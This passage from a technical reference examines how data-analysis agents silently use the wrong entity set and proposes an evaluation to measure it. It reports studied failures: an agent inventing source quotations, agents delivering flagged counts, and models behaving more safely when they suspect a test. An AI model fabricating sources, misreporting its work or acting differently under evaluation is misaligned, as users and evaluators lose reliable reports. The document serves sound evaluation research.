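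The sample has to include enough sites from each ending. A random sample of 50 from the whole file would contain only three or four .io sites. How many are enough depends on the size of the error:

- If 40% of an ending's sites are foreign, ten random sites will include at least one foreign site more than 99% of the time.
- If 5% are foreign, ten sites will include one only about 40% of the time, and the agent needs about 60 sites to raise that to 95%.

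Google's *Managing multi-regional and multilingual sites* lists 20 national endings that Google treats as generic, including .io, .ai, .co and .tv, because users and site owners often see them that way. The list is more useful for deciding which endings to sample first than for filtering. Removing all 20 would solve the .io problem but would also drop real Colombian companies and everything under the endings of Laos and Djibouti.

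For a database, the known answers can come from small test cases. If a test table contains one trial account, a query that fails to exclude trial accounts gives the wrong total, even if the company's real data currently has none. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) evaluated such tests on 144 queries that didn't follow the current business definitions. Comparing results on the current data detected 81, general-purpose tests detected 127, and tests designed around each definition's requirements detected 137. None of these methods rejected any of the 36 queries that agreed with the definitions throughout the tests.

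In the same experiment, after the definitions changed, 56 of 64 queries carried over from the old version were wrong. The tests therefore need updating, because a query that computed the requested set last year may compute a different one now, even if no one has edited it.

### Rerunning under another partition

The agent could also regroup the companies by the postal address on each website. If the order of the countries changes, the answer depends on the choice of grouping, and the user should know that.

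*UrbanTrace* (2026) describes a mapping tool with this check built in. In its main example, an analyst wants to know which New York neighborhoods most need after-school programs. Some data, such as school and library locations, comes as points, while poverty rates come by community district. The analyst can redo the map under different settings and see the difference on a second map, which marks new priority areas in green and former ones in red.

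The tool also distinguishes between numbers that can be added and numbers that can't. If two areas with 500 students each are merged, the new area has 1,000 students. But if both have a poverty rate of 20%, the new area's rate is still 20%, not 40%. An agent that adds rates while regrouping areas could wrongly conclude that the boundaries matter.

A result that changes under different boundaries is stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because two sets of boundaries may misplace the same streets and give the same wrong answer. *UrbanTrace* treats no single spatial unit as correct, which is reasonable for an open planning question. But when the user has named countries or a particular neighborhood, one partition is correct, and the others are useful only for testing how much the choice matters.

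### RADAR's rule for rejecting a filter

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to reduce the silent errors they had found in DS-STAR. RADAR checks an agent's steps against evidence the agent has collected from the data.

The agent must do its work through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query or submitting an answer. For each type, the agent must supply certain details, such as which tables a query uses and what to call its result. RADAR saves these details and its observations, such as row counts or how often each value appears. It compares the next query with these records before running it.

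Suppose the query contains the filter country = 'United States', but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The filter would match nothing, so RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the two values. It can do this only if it has a complete list of the column's values. A preview of ten rows without "United States" proves nothing about the rest of the table. RADAR uses this condition:

Complete(*T*, *c*) ⇔ 0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

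*L* is the list of values that the agent got by inspecting column *c* of table *T*. *d* is the number of different non-blank values in the column, and *τ* is the largest number of values that RADAR will list. For the condition to hold, *d* must be between 1 and *τ*, and *L* must have no repeats and contain exactly *d* values. If the column has three different values and the list has only two, the condition fails and RADAR allows the filter.

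RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist, and it rejects a join without a pairing condition unless the agent explicitly asks for every combination. When a filtered query returns no rows, RADAR reports the stored values but leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result can be correct. If a query crashes and a language model repairs it, RADAR rejects any repair that uses different data sources, but a repair that drops the region filter would pass because it still reads the same table.

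Yan and colleagues compared the two systems on the same 1,054 tasks with the same model:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR made 29% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR, but most of the improvement came from categories other than scope and selection. Scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161, so their share of silent errors rose from 42% to 56%.

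Looking at the data early helped at least as much as the checks. Without the checks, RADAR's silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When the agent instead started with only basic information about the files and no extracts from them, silent errors rose to 409. Even with this extra work, RADAR completed KramaBench for $1.16 in model costs, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR.

### Why "Fresno" passes

RADAR's filter rule can reject a value that isn't in the column, but "Fresno" is a valid value in both the city and county columns of the California schools database. A question about schools in the city can therefore become a query about the county without breaking the rule. *SPENCE* (2026) prints the layout of this database, which also has a column for the city in a school's mailing address in the main table and another county name column in a second table. A complete list of the values in either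 column would probably include Fresno.

Here the filter conflicts with what the user meant, and that conflict can't be detected from the stored values. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave the language model to interpret the question.

A checklist of required SQL terms has a similar gap. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) lets a model look up stored values, such as "CA" for California, and then test its query against ten rules. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 52% to 65%. One rule requires a count when the question contains "how many", and another requires the query to remove duplicates when the question contains a word like "unique" or "distinct". A question about how many patients had an abnormal blood test triggers only the first rule, so a query that counts blood tests instead of patients would pass.

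A language model can check whether the query fits the question, but it can also be wrong. *SQLens* (2025) includes a model-based check for errors such as failing to exclude inactive employees when the question is about active ones. It warns that such checks raise false alarms when the model misinterprets the question. In an example from *DCMM-SQL* (2025), a model treats San Joaquin as a city rather than a county and changes the filter to match. California has both a city and a county of that name, so unless the question made the choice clear, the change could make a correct set wrong.

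A successful query can reinforce the mistake of using the wrong set. In *MARS-SQL* (2025), a model filters schools by Fresno County and a school district, gets a list of ZIP codes, and concludes that it has found the right schools. The county may well be correct, but getting a list back doesn't show that it is.

Two of the seven checks can distinguish the city from the county. The declaration can require the type of place, so that the agent has to write "city" or "county" and the user can correct it. A known case also works, such as a school in Clovis, a separate city in Fresno County, which belongs in the county's list but not the city's.

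### What happens after a check fails

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a program that blocks results that fail a consistency check. SilentGuard is for data services that ignore part of a request without reporting an error. Of the 15 public research services tested, 11 had at least one such fault. In the worst case, a misnamed filter led to a count 691 times too large.

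In their main test, agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions, while the service made a mistake such as ignoring one of them. After each count, SilentGuard sends two more queries and tests whether the numbers add up:

N(*A* and *B*) + N(*A* and not *B*) = N(*A*)

Suppose the catalog has 120 liver samples, of which 30 are frozen. A working service returns 30 samples for a query for frozen liver samples and 90 for a query for those that aren't frozen, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the freezing condition, it returns 120 for each query. The sum is then 240, so the agent can't trust the count of frozen samples.

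Agents often reported a count even after it was flagged. They did so in 77.4% of cases when a second model saw the results of the check and flagged the count, and in 64.4% when an earlier version of the check gave a plain warning. Many had noticed the problem, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning.

Dip and colleagues then added a short instruction that allowed the agent to answer "cannot be determined". This cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The effect depended heavily on the model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. A similar instruction without the check changed almost nothing. SilentGuard takes the decision away from the model by withholding the count. The table gives averages for seven models on tasks with a fault:

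| Method | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

When SilentGuard prevented an error, the task nearly always went unanswered. When the service worked properly, agents were correct 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would let through 67 answers per 100 tasks, about two of them wrong, while agents without it would give 90 answers, about 22 of them wrong.

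The block also reduced wrong answers from more capable models. With the warning and permission to abstain, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers on 2.3% of the faulty tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra on 35.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 45.1%. With SilentGuard, none exceeded 1.4%.

A simpler check, which rejects any filter that isn't on a service's published list, produced more correct answers. On nine public services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one filter name changed. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the list check. After a rejection, an agent can look for the right name and try again.

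SilentGuard's main test can't show whether the agent chose the right set. Schools inside and outside the city of Fresno add up to all schools, and so do schools inside and outside the county. If 200 of 1,000 blood tests are abnormal and 800 are normal, the numbers add up even if the user asked about patients. The test can also miss double counting. In a later experiment where a join double-counted records, the test flagged the fault in only 15 of 36 tasks, because doubling all three numbers leaves the equation true.

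The response to a failed check should depend on how reliable the check is. SilentGuard blocks a result that fails an exact test and only warns about one that breaks a rule learned from earlier responses. Venkat and Anjali studied a system that combines several checks into one score but withholds the answer for a few serious failures, regardless of the other checks' results. A warning would suit a failed country-list check better than a block, since the check wrongly rejects .uk.

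### Auditing the record of an analysis

An auditor can also examine the trace of an agent's work. Dutta and Moharir list seven requirements for a sound trace. It must state the computation explicitly, be executable, and refer only to tables and columns that exist. Its operations must match the request, rerunning the trace must give the same result, the final answer must follow from the trace, and a reviewer must be able to inspect it.

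A test of an automatic version of this audit used 100 BIRD questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 with three kinds of instructions. The model gave 66 correct answers in total, and the trace failed the audit for 35 of them. The audit compared each query with a reference query and could reject a valid query written in a different way, so those 35 failures may include valid computations.

When the model was told to fill in the execution contract before writing the query, its traces passed the audit 40% of the time, compared with 39% when it went straight to the query. The sample was small, but the results don't suggest that declaring the set is enough by itself. Some queries didn't match their own contracts, for example because they lacked a filter. A program can catch that mismatch without a reference answer. But if the user asks about employees and the agent writes "people with a door badge" in the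 contract, the query will match the contract and the program will miss the error.

A narrower audit looks only at which tools the agent used. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, developed one for agents that extract values from datasheets for electronic components. They had found a model that gave correct values without opening the datasheet and made up the source text to go with them. Their detector flags a correct answer if the agent never navigated the document, or if it never used the search or table tools that would let it check what it had read.

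The detector flagged all 50 faulty runs that Ye and Lin created and none of 207 normal runs. It was certain to flag the faulty runs, because Ye and Lin had created the faults by removing the tools that the rules look for. The lack of false alarms is more informative, but the normal runs covered only 25 different values, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per value.

Ye and Lin also tested what happens when an agent uses its tools properly on the wrong document. In half of 100 runs the tools returned nothing, and in the other half they returned text from a decoy datasheet. The agents declined to answer in most runs. They answered in eight, always wrongly, and six of those answers came from the decoy. In one case, Claude was asked about a light sensor and copied the operating temperature of a motor driver. The two rules can't catch this, because the agent had navigated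 and searched as required.

This is close to using the wrong entity set, since each step is sound except for the choice of source. Ye and Lin did detect it with a different check. They searched the intended datasheet for the text the agent had quoted and found none of the 11 quotations from the decoy runs. The equivalent in a data analysis would be to look up a few members of the used set in an independent record of the requested set, such as a staff list for a question about employees.

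### Systems that answer only approved questions

Another approach limits the agent's choice of set. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for retail sales staff that Wu led at Apple and that ran for about two years. The system could answer only questions that matched one of a few thousand templates, such as "How many [product] did [city] have?" People who knew the data had decided in advance which table and columns each template used.

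A language model helped users state their question. If someone typed only "sales", the system asked for more details and then proposed a complete question, such as "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" Once the user confirmed it, a fixed program, rather than the language model, turned it into a query. If nothing matched, the system offered the nearest questions it could answer.

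Templates can prevent several of the errors in the earlier examples. A template for schools in a city always uses the city column, and the user sees the word "city" before seeing a number. The design also checks for requests that combine overlapping groups. A store could have more than one label, so adding up the sales for two labels might count some stores twice. The system should then point out the conflict and ask the user to resolve it.

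The approach still has two weaknesses for entity sets. A user may confirm a question without reading it carefully, and whoever wrote a template may have connected it to the wrong table. The second error would affect everyone who asks that question, but it would be easier to find and fix than an error a model makes only in some runs. Wu adds that a confirmation that omits the crucial detail is worse than none. For example, "Schools in Fresno, correct?" would reassure the user without settling which Fresno is meant.

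The main drawback is that the system can't answer most new kinds of question. Wu publishes no accuracy or usage figures, so it is unclear how often the system refused users' questions. Wu recommends the design when users can't check the query themselves, when they ask the same few types of question, and when a wrong number does more harm than a refusal. For requests outside the templates, Wu suggests a language model as a possible fallback, as long as the user can see whether the answer came from a template or the model.

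## How could an evaluation measure these substitutions directly?

A direct evaluation needs to compare entity sets and score disclosure. Two of the earlier tests each did one of these. The neuroscience test didn't score disclosure, and SpecBridge compared results instead of sets. The design below does both, but it is this reference's own proposal and is untested.

### Four versions of each task

Each task has a requested set and a tempting neighbor, a related set that the data makes easy to use. The agent works on four versions of the task in separate sessions:

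| Version | What the agent gets | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A column that identifies the requested set | Uses the requested set |
| Harder | No such column, but a second file from which the agent can work out the set | Uses the requested set |
| Absent | Neither the column nor the second file | Abstains, or offers the neighbor as a labeled proxy |
| Open | The Easy version's files, with wording that fits both sets | Gives both answers, asks, or names its set and mentions the other |

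The data always includes the neighbor, and the question changes only in the Open version. SpecBridge and Ambig-DS pair their tasks similarly, as do the abstention tests that include an answerable version of each unanswerable task.

An agent that uses the right set in the Easy version but the neighbor in the Harder one might be avoiding the extra work or unable to do it. To find out which, the evaluator can repeat the Harder version with an instruction to use the second file. If the agent then succeeds, it had the necessary skill.

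### One task in full

This task adapts the health inspector's question about Harbor, a neighborhood in an invented city. The user now asks for a share instead of a count: "What share of the open restaurants in the city's Harbor neighborhood failed their last inspection?" The Harder version has two files:

- **restaurants.csv** has one row per restaurant, with its license number, coordinates, ZIP code, post office, status and last inspection result.
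- **neighborhoods.geojson** has the city's official neighborhood boundaries.

As before, Harbor's ZIP code also covers part of the next neighborhood. Its post office is named Harbor too. The agent can select either set with one line of code:

```python
open_now[open_now["post_office"] == "Harbor"]   # 140 restaurants
open_now[open_now.within(harbor_boundary)]      # 96 restaurants
```

The first line works immediately. Before running the second, the agent has to load the boundary file, turn the coordinates into points, and make sure both files use the same coordinate system. The two sets give different answers:

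| Open restaurants | Number | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the neighborhood (requested set) | 96 | 24 | 25% |
| In the ZIP code but outside the neighborhood | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| In the ZIP code (tempting neighbor) | 140 | 28 | 20% |

The Easy version adds a neighborhood column to the restaurant table. The Absent version includes the restaurant table but has neither that column nor a boundary file. The Open version uses the Easy files but asks only about "the open restaurants in Harbor", which could mean the neighborhood or the postal area.

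Here is how four possible responses would score:

| Response | Set in the code | Harder version | Absent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% failed." | 96 in the neighborhood | Correct | Not possible without the boundaries |
| "20% failed." | 140 in the ZIP code | Silent substitution | Silent substitution |
| "20% failed. This covers Harbor's whole ZIP code, which extends beyond the neighborhood." | 140 in the ZIP code | Disclosed substitution | Acceptable proxy |
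| "I can't tell which restaurants are in the neighborhood." | None | False alarm | Correct abstention |

The third response is worse in the Harder version, where the agent could have used the right set. In the Open version, 25% and 20% are both valid, so an agent that gives only one has made an unreported choice. The evaluator should count such choices separately from substitutions.

### The four scores

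Suppose an agent attempts the Harder version of 100 different tasks. It uses the right set in 62, uses the neighbor in 30, and declines to answer eight. In 12 of the 30 substitutions, it tells the user. The scores are:

- Substitution rate = substitutions / tasks = 30 / 100 = 30%
- Disclosure rate = disclosed substitutions / all substitutions = 12 / 30 = 40%
- False alarm rate = unnecessary warnings, questions and abstentions / tasks = 8 / 100 = 8%
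- Overlap = members in both sets / members in either set

The remaining 18 tasks are silent substitutions. The evaluator should report false alarms alongside the substitution rate, so that an agent can't score well by refusing every task. A warning about a real substitution doesn't count as a false alarm.

For the Harbor task, the overlap between the ZIP code and the neighborhood is 96 / 140, or 69%. This score separates serious errors from trivial ones. If the agent's map software leaves out one restaurant on the boundary, the overlap is still 99%, and few users would call that a different set. The evaluator should choose a cutoff, such as 95%, before running the test.

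Overlap can also be low when the agent hasn't chosen the neighbor. If it doesn't convert the coordinates, for example, it may select no restaurants at all. An empty set is wrong, but it needs its own category because its cause and remedy are different.

The agent has to disclose the substitution in the final answer, since few users read its notes. A response headed "Restaurants in Harbor's ZIP code" names the set without mentioning that it differs from the neighborhood. A user who knows the city might notice the difference, so the evaluator could record this as partial disclosure.

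### Finding the used set

The evaluator can't identify the set from the agent's explanation, which may not match its code. The figure alone isn't enough either, because many different sets of restaurants have a failure rate of 20%.

An evaluator can determine which entities an analysis used by rerunning the executed code on a clean copy of the files. The evaluator finds the calculation that produced the reported percentage and changes it to return a list of the license numbers it used. A program then compares that list with the correct one. The list has to keep repeated entries, because an average over blood tests can include the same people as an average over patients but count some of them more than once.

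When code is too tangled for this, the evaluator can change the data and rerun the code. If the evaluator marks all 44 restaurants outside the neighborhood as failures, the ZIP code calculation gives 68 / 140, or 49%, while the neighborhood calculation still gives 25%. This test shows whether restaurants outside the neighborhood affected the answer. To check whether the code left out restaurants inside the neighborhood, the evaluator would need to make a similar change to their data.

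### Tasks where both sets give the same answer

If 11 of the 44 outside restaurants had failed instead of four, the ZIP code's failure rate would be 35 / 140, or 25%. An agent that used the wrong set would then pass any test that checks only the answer.

Existing benchmarks can pass a wrong query when the test database doesn't expose the error. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked a necessary DISTINCT but passed because the test database had no duplicates. *SpotIt* (2025) searched for small databases on which a generated query and its reference query return different results, and found 207 generated queries that had passed the official tests but didn't match the reference. When *SynSQL* (2026) required queries to be right on several databases instead of one, accuracy on BIRD fell by 6% to 9%.

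An evaluator who sees only answers has to drop tasks where the wrong entity set gives the same answer as the right one, as Xu and colleagues do when a choice doesn't change the result. If the evaluator can read the code, they should keep these tasks and score the entity set the code uses, because agents may behave differently on them than on tasks where the substitution changes the answer.

### How many tasks are enough?

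The 18 silent substitutions in 100 tasks are only an estimate of the agent's true rate. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of tasks, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 100, this gives (0.199 ± 0.078) / 1.038, or about 12% to 27%. A second agent with 25 silent substitutions might therefore be no worse than the first. The disclosure rate is even less certain, with an interval of about 25% to 58%, because it is based on only 30 substitutions.

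In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against the more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If an agent makes no errors in a test, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the test doesn't prove that the agent never makes errors.

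An agent that makes zero substitutions in 100 tasks could still have a true substitution rate of about 3%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making none. In general, zero substitutions in *n* tasks are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 / *n*, so an evaluator needs about 300 tasks without a substitution to claim a rate below 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, uses this rule to choose its sample size. Even 300 tasks are too few to rule out rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with one harmful output per 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none in a 313-prompt test.

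These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Running 20 tasks five times each provides less information than running 100 different tasks once each, because the agent may repeat its mistakes. Ten questions about the same restaurant file have a similar problem.

Pairing the Easy and Harder versions of each task makes some comparisons more precise. Suppose the agent uses the neighbor in the Easy version of seven tasks and the Harder version of 30, with five tasks in both groups. Then two tasks go wrong only in the Easy version and 25 only in the Harder one. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

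### Removing the data that decides the answer

Zhang and Li (2026) have already tried parts of this design in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, which tested whether agents' answers depend on the data they receive. For 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made several versions of each dataset. In one version they shuffled the data without changing the evidence, in another they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in a third they reversed the evidence so that a different answer became correct. To confirm that each edit had worked, they recalculated a statistic they had chosen in advance.

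In one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of cell in human tendon, and the correct answer was PECAM1. After the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 runs still gave it as the answer, and the benchmark marked every one correct. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the researchers instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, only five of the 16 runs changed their answer.

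Across the six questions of this type, three Claude models flagged the deleted gene in 24% of runs. The rate for individual questions ranged from 0% to 33%, so six questions give only a rough estimate. The definition of a flag is also strict. Opus noticed the deletion in its PECAM1 runs, but they didn't count because it reported that the data partly supported its answer.

These agents mostly answered from memory or by ruling out the other options, so the 24% doesn't measure how often agents disclose substitutions. Some of the other edits are closer to the Absent version. One edit removed every cell from teeth with deep decay, the group the question was about. Agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Biomni each reported that the group was missing, then answered from general knowledge.

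The answer format contributed to the problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs where the evidence was missing and in none of the runs with the original data. A test of substitution should therefore make clear that the agent may decline to answer. Otherwise, it will partly measure how closely the agent follows the answer format.

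The agents' prior knowledge also mattered. The Claude models got 83% of the questions right without any data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The Harbor task uses an invented city for the same purpose, so the agent can't rely on prior knowledge of where the neighborhood ends.

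Small traces of an edit can reveal the test to the agent. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program. In the Absent version of the Harbor task, the evaluator would also have to delete any mention of the boundary file from the documentation.

### Planting a similar entity

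*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a second design, using nine online shopping workflows already running on an industrial platform, with inputs drawn from real logs. The researchers stopped each workflow at a chosen point and gave the agent the record so far, with either the correct value, an obvious failure, or a plausible wrong value as the result at that point. The agent then continued on its own. Every model therefore met the same error at the same point, which wouldn't happen if each one worked from the beginning.

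With the correct value, the ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks. With the plausible wrong value, they completed 28% to 40%. Some of the wrong values resemble a change of entity set:

| What the wrong value was | Cases | Agent noticed and acted | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category that was too broad or too narrow | 17 | 10% | 14% |
| A neighboring category | 20 | 12% | 20% |
| A similar but different entity | 23 | 26% | 51% |
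| A number in a neighboring range | 32 | 34% | 22% |

Categories that were too broad or too narrow did the most damage, and agents detected them least often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks wrong only in context. For example, "blockchain" looks like a normal interest unless someone checks what the user watches, which is mostly local football.

RITE measures recovery from a tool's mistake, but in a silent substitution the agent makes the mistake itself. Recovery may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because the agent could get the right value by calling the tool again. The method could still extend the Harder version. For example, a file search for "Harbor" might return the postal area first and the neighborhood boundaries further down, and the evaluator could check whether the agent looks past the first result.

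The researchers required that the right and wrong values lead to distinguishable answers, but a model that reviewed the cases judged that 21 of the 167 wrong values wouldn't change the business outcome. In one of these cases, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds were both above a 60-second threshold.

### Are the temptations realistic?

An evaluator can raise or lower the substitution rate by choosing which similar but wrong entity set is available. An AI is more likely to substitute a post office that shares the neighborhood's name than a bare ZIP code, so a test made only of shared names would exaggerate the problem. The evaluator could run the Harbor task with each and report the two rates separately.

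Real mistakes are a good source of neighbors, such as the Flint ZIP codes, the microscope planes that agents treated as sessions, and the visit dates used in place of diagnosis dates. But a test built entirely from known failures would overstate how often agents fail on ordinary requests.

The Open version needs human review, because wording that seems ambiguous may become clear once someone looks at the files. Stoisser and colleagues had reviewers check four things in each ambiguous task:

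1. At least two readings are reasonable.
2. They remain reasonable after someone has read both the request and the data.
3. The choice between them matters to the result.
4. The edit hasn't changed anything else about the task.

Reviewers should make the opposite check on the Harder version. If they think a sensible analyst could read "the city's Harbor neighborhood" as the postal area, the task belongs in the Open group.

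### Errors by the judge

Code can identify which entity set an analysis used, but checking whether the final answer discloses a substitution requires reading it. Many evaluations use a language model for this. In RITE, people reviewed 100 runs and considered 89 of the tasks solved, while the model judge, which applied a stricter standard, accepted only 69. The automatic labels for whether an agent had noticed the error matched the human majority in 87 of 100 runs.

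A judge that knows the expected answer can also reward the wrong behavior. Zhang and Li gave judges the benchmark's original answers without telling them that the data might have changed. A run that followed the reversed evidence outscored one that ignored it only 12% of the time. That share rose to 83% when Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the expected answer wasn't enough. An evaluation of disclosure could avoid much of this problem by giving the judge the set that the code used and asking only whether the agent told the user about it.

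With 30 substitutions, people can read every answer. For larger tests, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends having people label a random sample and using their labels to correct the LLM judge's estimate. Suppose the judge marks 42% of 500 substitutions as disclosed. In a random sample of 50, it marks 20 as disclosed and people mark 14. The judge's rate in the sample is 12 points too high, so the simplest correction lowers the overall estimate to 30%. The interval around that estimate also has to reflect how few answers people labeled. Arawjo found that the correction is still needed when judges and people agree closely.

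### Models that recognize a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may check its work more carefully than usual. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. Some models' visible reasoning suggested such suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks where the model gave a single response and 6% of those where it acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others.

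That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behavior, since the more obvious hazards may also look more like tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that stated suspicion often accompanies safer behavior, but also that adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. None of this research concerns data analysis.

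Checking the visible reasoning also fails to catch models that recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare records of simulated tests with records of real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the simulated record more realistic in only 10% of pairs. In a set of coding tests, running the agent inside ordinary coding software raised the figure from 9% to 21%, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

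A data task can be more realistic than these simulations because it doesn't need an invented conversation. The evaluator can use real files, run the agent in the software customers use, and place the test tasks among ordinary requests. However, real files bring back the problem of prior knowledge. The evaluator could include both real and invented places and check whether the substitution rates differ.

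### From test tasks to everyday requests

Equal numbers of the four versions are useful for comparisons, but users don't send requests in those proportions. Suppose a review of a company's past requests finds the mix in this table, and the test finds these rates of silent substitution or, for open requests, unreported choices:

| Version | Share of real requests | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
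| Easy | 70% | 2% |
| Harder | 20% | 18% |
| Absent | 5% | 40% |
| Open | 5% | 50% |

The simple average of the four rates is 27.5%. The average weighted by the company's requests is 9.5% (1.4 + 3.6 + 2 + 2.5). Another company might use the same agent but keep its customer records in five incompatible systems, making Harder requests much more common. The evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each version so each company can apply its own weights.

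The weights don't correct for a narrow choice of subjects. An agent that handles maps well may still confuse patients with blood tests, so the evaluation should cover several kinds of entity and report results for each. If 100 tasks were divided equally among five kinds, even a perfect score on the 20 tasks for one kind would be consistent with a true substitution rate of about 14%.
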